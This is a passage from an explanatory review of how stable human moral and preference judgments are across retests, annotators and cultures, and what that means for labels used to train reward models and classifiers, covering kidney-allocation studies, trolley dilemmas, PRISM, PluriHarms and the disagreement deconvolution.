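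A participant judging contested pair 2 might give 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 0.8 for a dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting, and ignore the rest. (These weights are invented.) The first patient then scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 and the second scores 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. With a gap of 0.2, the formula gives her a 55 percent chance of choosing the first patient, so she would often change her answer. Another participant who gives 0.3 points for each year gained, with the other weights unchanged, would score the patients 4.8 and 6.6 and pick the second 86 percent of the time.

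In the contested pairs, the further apart a participant's scores for the two patients were, the more consistently she chose the same one (correlation 0.54). Part of this correlation comes from the study's design, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the choices used to estimate the weights, so always choosing the same patient also pushed the estimated scores apart. But the slower answers and the near-perfect stability of the clear pairs also suggest that people are less consistent when their scores are close.

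This creates a problem for anyone who wants to learn a person's moral standards, because the hard cases that reveal how she trades one consideration against another are also the ones where she is likely to answer differently if asked again. Her answers to easy cases are dependable but reveal little about those trade-offs, since many different sets of weights lead to the same choice. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case switching answers was consistent with their view.

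### Models trained on different days

A changed answer on one pair might hardly affect a model trained on many pairs. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each participant's answers from each session. They then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two.

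| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of a simulated participant who follows a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

In Study Two, the simulated participant always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used the other features only to break ties. Models trained on different sessions of its choices still disagreed on 11 percent of pairs, because each session provides only about 60 choices to learn from. By this comparison, limited data could account for more than half of the 20 percent disagreement between two sessions of a real participant. The rest suggests that people weighed the features somewhat differently from day to day.

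Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with strangers. Their comparison probably understates the difference. To compare strangers, they used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which had up to ten times as much data as the single-session models they used to compare people with themselves. With one session each, two strangers' models would probably have agreed less.

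### Sacrificing one to save five

Moral psychologists more often ask whether someone should act at all than which of two patients should get a kidney. They use sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save several others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave six of these dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all British, and repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

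The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of all ratings changed, by an average of two points. In 14 percent of cases, the participant crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. Within about a week, 54 percent of participants reversed at least one of their six answers.

How often participants reversed their answer depended on the story. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, and 20 percent of participants reversed their answer. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Only 8 percent reversed that answer, and 70 percent gave exactly the same rating both times. Yet the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.61, which was below average, probably because most participants'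 ratings were similar to one another's. That similarity lowers a correlation, just as it lowered kappa for coherence in HelpSteer2. A developer who looked only at correlations would therefore mistake one of the most stable answers for one of the least stable.

Most of the changes in participants' ratings seem to have been wavering rather than the result of reflection. If participants had thought the stories over and found better reasons, their second answers would deserve more trust than their first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing back 241 of them for a third round. A change made for a reason should last, but when people had changed their rating of a story between the first two rounds, their odds of changing it again were about three times as high as other people's. Only 16 percent said they had changed their mind about any story after thinking or talking about it, and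 they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Scores on questionnaires about open-mindedness and reflective thinking were weak predictors of who would change.

### Single verdicts and general dispositions

A person who gives different answers to the same story might still have a stable attitude, such as a general reluctance to harm one person for the benefit of others. Averaging their answers to different questions should reveal it, because the random errors partly cancel out.

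Suppose ratings of one dilemma have a variance of 100 across people, of which 30 comes from a general outlook that affects every dilemma, 36 from lasting views about the particular story, and 34 from noise. The retest correlation is then 0.66, because the outlook and the story-specific views both persist. If a researcher averages each person's ratings of five such dilemmas, the outlook contributes 30 as before, but the story-specific part shrinks to 36/5 = 7.2 and the noise to 34/5 = 6.8. The retest correlation rises to 37.2/44, or 0.85, even though people are no more consistent on any single dilemma.

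The calculation assumes that people have a general outlook and that the noise in their answers is independent from one question to the next. If people had only separate views about separate stories, averaging would leave the correlation at 0.66. Averaging also would not remove the effect of a bad mood that made someone harsher on all five stories.

The evidence that averages are steadier than single ratings is weak. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which Helzer and colleagues asked people the same five yes-or-no dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart, and averaged each person's answers. The figure for these averages was also 0.66, no better than for single ratings. Yes-or-no answers are cruder than a seven-point scale, so each may have contained more noise. Noise shared across the dilemmas, or the lack of a general outlook, would explain the result equally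 well.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people about general moral statements and combines their answers into scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite, the retest correlations of these scores ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity, with an average of 0.72. In another, they ranged from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity, with an average of 0.59. The retest correlations for single verdicts on dilemmas fall between these two averages.

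*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that judgments about moral dilemmas were about as stable as judgments about the statements in two moral questionnaires. Rehren had predicted that judgments about dilemmas would be less stable, which is plausible because dilemmas are designed to pull people in two directions. Changing one's answer therefore does not seem to be peculiar to far-fetched scenarios.

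### Repeating a choice between chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer to your own question should be easier to judge than a moral dilemma, which is unfamiliar to most people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same.

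Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again. They chose the same answer in 51 of them (68 percent). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better (73.9 percent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it only slightly better (58.6 percent).

Random answers would match less than half the time here, because participants could also switch to "about the same". Someone who chose that option 18 percent of the time, as participants did across the main dataset, and otherwise answered at random would repeat an answer in about 41 percent of cases. So even the slight preferences probably contain some information.

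The difference between strong and slight preferences fits the kidney results, but the sample is too small to establish it. A gap of 15 points between groups of 46 and 29 could easily arise by chance, and the 75 comparisons come from only ten people, so they are not independent. The figures may also be higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference to the answer. They nonetheless acted on the result and used only the "much better" judgments, 291 pairs in all, to train and test their model, which makes the labels steadier but leaves out most of the close calls.

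### Answers with no opinion behind them

Someone who chooses an answer 68 percent of the time may have a weak preference, or may have none and be choosing because the form requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues try to separate these cases by sorting annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one.

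Some annotators in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Researchers collected 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Response type | Example | Scores by one annotator | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
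| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a different remedy for each type. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and address artifacts by making the task clearer or screening annotators better. They think only genuine preferences are ready for methods that represent a range of opinions.

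The researchers acknowledge that the 44 cases cannot show how common each type is, because they chose only inconsistent ones. The cases came from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, of which 20 percent differed by 15 points or more. Ghafouri and colleagues instead emphasize that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. Both figures can be true only if people with many pairs were much more consistent than people with few, and a rate based on one or two pairs is not a reliable measure of a person's consistency.

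The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment of what someone could plausibly care about. They labeled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could imagine no preference about a greeting. An inattentive annotator would leave the same record. The earlier conversation may matter too, because the researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not what came before. "You're welcome!" can be a good or bad reply depending on the advice that preceded it.

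Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, although the paper's main concern is labels on values. Three of the 4 were constructed preferences, and the fourth was the one unsettled case. The PRISM evidence therefore comes mostly from small talk and factual questions, and we can learn little from it about how people judge harm or politics.

### Rewording the question

For harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. No annotator had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They judged the prompts in three pairs to be equivalent, and one prompt to be worse than the other in the remaining four.

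On the equivalent pairs, 71 percent of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

That is hard to defend as a considered view of the two requests. Other differences are easier to defend, because embeddings pick out texts on the same subject whether or not they ask for the same thing. One supposedly equivalent pair concerned finding weaknesses in an app. The first prompt specified "without exploiting them" and the second asked for detailed steps. By the researchers' own rule that a stated safety purpose makes a prompt less harmful, an annotator could reasonably have rated the second one higher. (The annotator they single out did the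 opposite, with 93 for the first and 12 for the second.)

The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms, that 36 percent of similar pairs were inconsistent, is less useful because it counts every gap of 15 points or more, including those on the four pairs where one prompt was in fact worse. On those four pairs, annotators rated the wrong prompt as worse by more than 15 points only 8 percent of the time.

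### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pulls the verdicts towards leniency, so it does not simply average out.

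The rating scale could produce much of this pattern by itself. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 will be perfectly consistent, however carelessly he reads, while one who rates most prompts near 60 can vary in both directions. Someone who gives everything 0 would also be perfectly consistent, but if more annotators are at the top of the scale than at the bottom, the consistent group will be the stricter one. Removing inconsistent annotators would then remove people with moderate views along with people who answer at random. Removing the same number of randomly chosen annotators would also flip some verdicts, and the 18.6 percent means little until those flips are subtracted.

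Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, and because they vary with wording and subject. This argument is stronger for the reworded harm prompts than for PRISM, where scoring a plain greeting 10 and then 100 is itself a failure on an unambiguous item. The researchers also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

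Other critics say that a better statistical model could account for the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a single noise term would fail to distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording. They concede that an annotator who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it.

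The kidney and dilemma studies suggest that weak preferences explain much of the wavering. Participants repeated their choice on a contested kidney pair about four times in five, and their ratings of dilemmas correlated at 0.66. If they had no views on these questions, their answers on different days would have been unrelated. They also wavered most where their own weights made the options nearly equal, as people with real but competing concerns would.

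Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a small set of repeated items would be enough to gauge how stable the labels are, in response to the practical objection that repeating questions costs too much. They leave open how common non-attitudes are across preference datasets, and whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

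## How to tell response noise from lasting disagreement

Suppose 100 annotators each compare two chatbot answers once, and 50 choose A and 50 choose B. The annotators may all be wavering, so that each would choose A on about half of all days. Or 50 may firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. Or none may have a preference, and they all picked at random because the form required a choice. A developer would want to average out the wavering in the first case, consider serving the two groups differently in the second, and ask the annotators a better question in the third.

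Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that one-off choices cannot separate these cases, and worked out which extra questions can:

| Behind the 50/50 split | One forced choice each | Same people asked twice | "No preference" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50/50 | Half change their answer | 50/50, nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 50/50 | Nobody changes | 50/50, nobody abstains |
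| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | Half change their answer | Everyone abstains |

To tell firm disagreement, wavering and indifference apart, a developer needs to ask people the same question twice and let them abstain. People who firmly disagree with each other will repeat their answers, while wavering and indifferent people may both change theirs. Abstentions identify the indifferent people, but they don't separate people who waver from those who firmly disagree, because both groups choose an answer.

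### Lean, lasting disagreement and missing preference

In the model that Saravanan and colleagues use, an annotator who faces a question prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no preference (0). If the form forces a choice, someone with no preference tosses a fair coin. Each annotator has a long-run average, m, for that question. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1, and someone who prefers A three times in four and B otherwise has an m of 0.5. Three quantities then describe the group:

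- The lean, μ, is the average of m across annotators.
- Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same long-run average and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- Missing preference, α, is the share of answers that come from people with no preference at that moment.

One-off forced choices reveal only the lean, μ, because the share of annotators who choose A is (1 + μ)/2. Missing preference, α, and lasting disagreement, τ, can still take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If 70 percent of annotators choose A, the lean is 0.4, but missing preference could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and lasting disagreement anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

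If 40 percent of annotators firmly prefer A and the other 60 percent have no preference, half of the indifferent group will pick A, which gives 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. Nobody in that 30 percent prefers B, even though they look like a minority whose views deserve protection. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because a real 30 percent minority would produce the same split. When two situations produce the same one-off choices, any method that uses only those choices to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

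An abstain option measures α directly, as the share of people who use it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used a related method. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and could tick several labels to express doubt. They ticked only one label in 83 percent of responses, and the researchers concluded that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. But a person can be sure of one label today and equally sure of another in two weeks, as some of the crowd workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' retest may have been.

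### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Researchers can calculate lasting disagreement from how often two annotators disagree with each other and how often one annotator disagrees with herself.

Let p be the probability that a particular annotator chooses A. If she answers twice, she gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), since she can choose A and then B, or B and then A. Averaged over all annotators, this is

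D_same = 2 × (average of p − average of p²)

Two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability

D_diff = 2 × (average of p − (average of p)²)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

D_diff − D_same = 2 × (average of p² − (average of p)²) = 2 × variance of p

Because m = 2p − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of p. The gap between the two rates is therefore τ/2, half the lasting disagreement.

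Ann and Ben, two invented annotators, pick the concise answer 73 and 27 percent of the time. In a large pool where half the people are like Ann and half like Ben, two random annotators disagree 50 percent of the time. When asked again, each annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer 39 percent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Lasting differences between people account for only the remaining 11 points, about a fifth of the disagreement, even though the two groups have opposite priorities.

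### What has to be true of the annotators

The identity assumes that each annotator's p stays the same between the two occasions. If someone changes her mind for good, the calculation counts the change as noise. The identity also assumes that, given p, her two answers are independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the calculation will underestimate her noise.

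Because a variance is never negative, the assumptions imply that people cannot disagree with themselves more than with each other, which researchers can check. The Estonian annotators studied by Gailit and colleagues failed a version of this check, since they agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. The identity would give a meaningless answer for their data.

It also matters whether people with no preference choose each answer equally often. Suppose they give 40 percent of the responses and pick the longer answer three times in four. If everyone else splits evenly, the longer answer wins 60 percent of the choices, entirely because of people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the strength of this kind of bias is unknown, one-off choices do not reveal even which answer is more popular among people who have a preference. Randomising the answers'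 positions removes a bias towards the left-hand answer, but not one towards longer answers.

Abstentions also need careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. Some people may choose this option because they have no view, and others because it saves effort. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a single abstain button groups people who find the answers equally good with people who find them impossible to compare. Separate buttons would distinguish the two groups.

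So far, tests of these results have used only simulated annotators who meet the assumptions. For each simulated question, the correct action was one of three: average out the noise, personalise, or ask for more information. The simulation supplied 512 one-off choices per question and between 2 and 64 extra answers of each of the other kinds. A rule based on one-off choices alone did about as well as guessing, and only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three actions. These tests confirm the algebra but don't show how closely real annotators fit the model.

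The method also needs many answers. If the true level of lasting disagreement on a question is 0.35 and opinion is evenly split, 64 people who answer twice give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.12, so the result could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. Datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference have three to five labels per item and no planned repeats, so a developer would have to repeat a sample of questions and pool the answers to those that seem alike.

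### Splitting the disagreement over two kidneys

Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study is one of the few that repeated its questions enough to apply the identity to real people's answers. The researchers did not separate response noise from lasting disagreement, but their published averages allow a rough calculation.

On contested pair 2, 52.9 percent of choices went to one patient and 47.1 percent to the other. Two randomly drawn participants would therefore disagree about 50 percent of the time (2 × 0.529 × 0.471). Boerstler and colleagues report an average stability of 86.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across participants. The average chance that a participant gives two different answers is then

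2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) = 0.19

The gap is about 0.30, so roughly three fifths of the disagreement is lasting and the rest is response noise. By the same calculation, the lasting shares for the other two contested pairs are 56 and 58 percent.

On clear pair 1, 99.2 percent of choices went to the same patient. Two participants would disagree with each other 1.6 percent of the time, and one participant would disagree with herself about 1.7 percent of the time. The small difference comes from rounding and averaging, and the data show no sign of lasting disagreement. The few choices for the less popular patient look like slips.

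Participants could not abstain, so some of the noise on contested pair 2 may come from people who had no preference and answered at random. Under the model, the share of such answers cannot exceed twice the rate of self-disagreement. For this pair, that limit is about 39 percent.

The three-fifths figure is probably a little too high, because the stability measure tends to be inflated when people see a pair only 10 to 20 times. Correcting for this lowers the lasting share to between 57 and 59 percent. The figures come from summary statistics for only 52 people. The researchers also chose these pairs to divide people, so the result cannot be applied to kidney decisions in general.

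With other labels, much less of the disagreement may be lasting. The crowd workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' retest disagreed with each other in 33.3 percent of cases and with themselves in 25.8 percent. Subtracting the second figure from the first, which also works with more than two labels, leaves 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement. A developer who treated every split among these workers as a difference in outlook would mostly be modelling noise.

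### The disagreement deconvolution

Several years before this proof, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They wanted to know why programs that detect toxic comments scored well in tests while people complained about their mistakes. The tests compared each program's verdict with the majority label. Gordon and colleagues instead asked what share of people would agree with the verdict, after setting aside slips in those people's labeling.

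Their method starts from the primary label, which is the label a person would give most often if she judged the same item attentively many times without remembering her earlier answers. The flip probability, f, is the chance that any one label differs from her primary label. With two possible labels, she contradicts herself when exactly one of two answers is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

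f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to calculate this for every person and item, so the researchers pooled items with similar levels of disagreement. They used a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 1.8 million comments and 100,696 repeated labels. On comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so f is about 0.18.

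The next step removes the expected flips from the observed labels. If s is the share of annotators who chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is

(s − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment that 60 percent called toxic, this gives about 65 percent toxic and 35 percent acceptable. About 54 percent of the original labels were primary "toxic" labels, 28 percent were primary "acceptable" labels and 18 percent were flips. If f is larger than the minority's share, the formula gives a negative number, and the method sets that share to zero. The method can therefore remove a small group with a firm view if the comment they labeled is pooled with others on which people change their answers more often.

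Finally, the method draws several labels (here, ten) for each comment from the adjusted shares and compares the program's verdict with each one.

To check the method, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which one person had labeled the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as the primary label. The adjustment closed 27 percent of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy measured against these primary labels.

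A primary label also doesn't show how strongly someone leans. In the pool of people like Ann and Ben, half have A as their primary label and half have B, so the deconvolution would report an even split. But by the identity, only a fifth of their disagreement is lasting. The deconvolution estimates what each person would usually choose, while the identity measures how much of the disagreement would remain after repeated labeling. Someone with no preference has no primary label, and the formula divides by zero because f is 0.5.

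### Estimating flips without repeats

For datasets with no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a technique borrowed from film recommendation, to predict each annotator's label from the labels of people who usually agree with her. They treat the share of wrong predictions as the flip probability.

This method works with one-off labels by linking each person's answers across many items and assuming that lasting opinions follow shared patterns. If someone firmly holds a view that people who usually agree with her reject, the method counts it as a flip. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it handles such outliers badly. In a dataset on adult content in web pages, it estimated an average flip probability of 0.226, while repeated labeling gave 0.054. On the Jigsaw comments the two estimates were closer, at 0.163 and 0.122.

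Later methods have the same aim but use other information. *Jury Learning*, which Gordon published with other colleagues a year later, predicts individual annotators' labels. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG, which uses annotators' backgrounds, to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreement. It recovered the right labels better than traditional methods on synthetic data, and models trained on its output also performed better. But a firm opinion unrelated to an annotator's background would presumably still be hard to distinguish from a mistake.

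Researchers also still estimate noise as a single figure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in Anthropic's public preference labels at 39 percent and in SHP, another human-labeled dataset, at 48 percent. Without repeats, we can't know how many of the annotators whose labels were flagged would give the same label again. Yeh and colleagues relabelled Anthropic items and found few plain mistakes among those on which careful annotators split, which is a reason for caution about the 39 percent figure.

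### The agreement ceiling

If annotators hold different lasting opinions, no single answer can satisfy all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a predictor can reach when it gives one answer per item. Suppose everyone agrees about one comment, 80 percent agree about a second and 60 percent about a third. A predictor that always gives the majority's answer will match 80 percent of labels on average, which is the agreement ceiling for these three comments.

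Gordon and colleagues estimated such ceilings by scoring an imaginary "oracle" that always knows the majority label. In an ordinary test it would be right every time. These are its accuracies when individual labels are the standard:

| Task | Labels as given | After removing estimated flips |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
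| Naming the object in a small photo | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The method attributes the difference between the columns to flips. The remaining disagreement is the gap between the second column and 100 percent. The credibility figures are the least certain because they come from 26 crowd workers judging 50 articles, with no repeated judgments. For adult content, the ceiling is 79.5 percent when estimated from actual repeats, but 83.5 percent when estimated with the recommendation technique.

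For toxic comments, the researchers reported ROC AUC, which is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The oracle's score fell from 1 to 0.73. On the comments it classified as toxic, 77 percent of the primary labels were "toxic", but these made up only 49 percent of all primary "toxic" labels. The rest came from people who were in the minority on their comment.

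A real classifier, a type of neural network called an LSTM, scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the adjusted ones, almost the same as the oracle. LSTMs have since become less common for such work, but a newer model would have much the same limit because it comes from the annotators.

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of every measure they report. The oracle treats a comment that 40 percent of people find toxic and one that nobody does as equally acceptable. A classifier that gives graded scores could rank the first above the second, so a ROC AUC above 0.73 is possible. The real classifier also caught slightly more of the "toxic" labels than the oracle, 49.9 percent against 49.4 percent. The 0.73 is best understood as the score of a classifier that always predicts the majority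 label.

A developer cannot determine from a low ceiling whose answer to use. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method disadvantages minorities by giving every annotator one vote. It also gives a program no credit for matching an annotator's second choice, even if she would have accepted either answer.

### When people read the question differently

Both the identity and the deconvolution count a person's consistent answers as her opinion. But annotators who each interpret "helpful" in their own fixed way will also give the same labels if asked again a month later. Under the identity, their disagreement counts as lasting, and a developer may build two versions of a chatbot when a clearer question would have resolved the disagreement.

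Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ may reflect different marking standards or readings of the task, as well as different values. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly distinguishes label noise, where the reported label does not match the rater's own judgment, from differences in how raters interpret the criteria.

Annotators can also disagree without their labels showing it. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. In about 13 percent of the items, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently.

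Researchers need more than repeated answers to find such cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, or using a technique called differential item functioning. The technique compares people from different groups who score alike on related questions and checks whether they still answer one question differently. If they do, the groups may understand that question differently.

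A developer can also clarify the instructions and ask again. If people disagreed because they read the question differently, the disagreement should shrink. But Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. Either the definition was too vague, or people who understood it the same way still disagreed about what counted as hate speech.

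## Which moral judgments hold across cultures

When an annotator in Ohio labels a theft "wrong", a developer needs to know whether people in Ghana or Japan would agree. Psychologists and anthropologists have long studied this, mostly without AI in mind. Their answers seem to conflict, partly because two societies can agree about one aspect of an act and disagree about another.

Two societies that both consider stealing wrong agree on the direction of that judgment. They differ in its strength if one punishes a thief with a fine and the other with a beating. They differ in how they rank duties if, when a father orders his son to steal, one puts obedience first and the other puts honesty first. A label of "wrong" or "not wrong" records only direction. A rating from 1 to 9 also records strength, and a choice between two bad outcomes records rank.

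### Seven kinds of cooperation

John Locke argued in 1690 that almost every moral rule is slighted or condemned by at least one whole society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such societies. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. From game theory, they derived seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every society to approve of: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

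They tested this on ethnographies (accounts anthropologists write after living in a society) from 60 societies chosen to represent the world's cultures. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then did the same for the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant.

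In 961 of the 962 observations in the final count, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

The coders agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.58. On dividing disputed goods, they agreed on 87 percent of the paragraphs but had a kappa of 0.14, because few paragraphs mentioned the behaviour and the third coder had counted sharing of every kind. The coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgment, never about whether the judgment was positive or negative, and they settled all differences by discussion.

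### What counting mentions can show

The result is this lopsided partly because the coding rules counted a paragraph as approval if it merely contained a phrase like "family loyalty" or "property rights". Words like these already imply approval. If a man charged a lion and his neighbours thought him a fool, an ethnographer would probably call him reckless rather than brave, and the paragraph would not count as disapproval of bravery.

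The number of societies behind each claim also varies greatly. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, but approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine. If those nine were a random sample, there would be a 5 percent chance of finding no exception even if 28 percent of all societies disapproved (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). For property, the same calculation gives a disapproval rate of about 5 percent. A missing mention does not mean that people lack the value. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values recorded (correlation 0.43), which suggests that many gaps come from thin coverage.

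In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a program to count words. They compiled a list of words and phrases for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and calculated the share of each paragraph's words that came from each list. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which word counts indicated that a value was present.

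| Behaviour | Hand coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15% | 58% | 47% |

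The program's figures are mostly too high. Human coders found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The program correctly flagged 110 of these but also flagged 469 others, so about four in five of its detections were wrong. Its agreement with the human coders (kappa) ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the values are probably about as common in the other 196 societies as in the original 60. That is reasonable as a claim about how often ethnographers discuss a topic, but it is weaker evidence of approval, because a word count doesn't distinguish praise from its absence. For example, one ethnographer used heroic words to write that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of honour or "brave, aggressive masculinity".

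Labels coded from ethnographies also miss disagreement within a culture, because the ethnographer reports what "the Navajo" or "the Maasai" believe as a group. Ethnographers can contradict each other too. Alfano and colleagues quote one who says the Navajo expect every debt and favour to be repaid, and another who says they see help as free and feel no obligation to return it.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, objected that the seven behaviours leave out much of morality. He wrote that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that a stranger who punched someone in the face would be condemned anywhere. Curry and colleagues replied that people condemn harm when it is uncooperative, as in battery, and approve of it when it serves cooperation, as in punishment or self-defence. This reply makes the theory hard to refute,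 because its defenders can describe many exceptions as one form of cooperation overriding another. Curry and colleagues explain the exception in Chuuk this way, saying that respect for a show of dominance outweighed respect for property there. Whether or not the theory is right, no society in these records treats helping relatives or being loyal to one's group as generally bad.

Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly any society held a value or what it did when two values conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Some imposed an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others put the group's peace above it.

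### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

To compare the strength of moral judgments, researchers have to ask people in many places the same question. The most widely used questions are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one worker. The Loop case is the same, except that the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body didn't stop it. In the Footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it.

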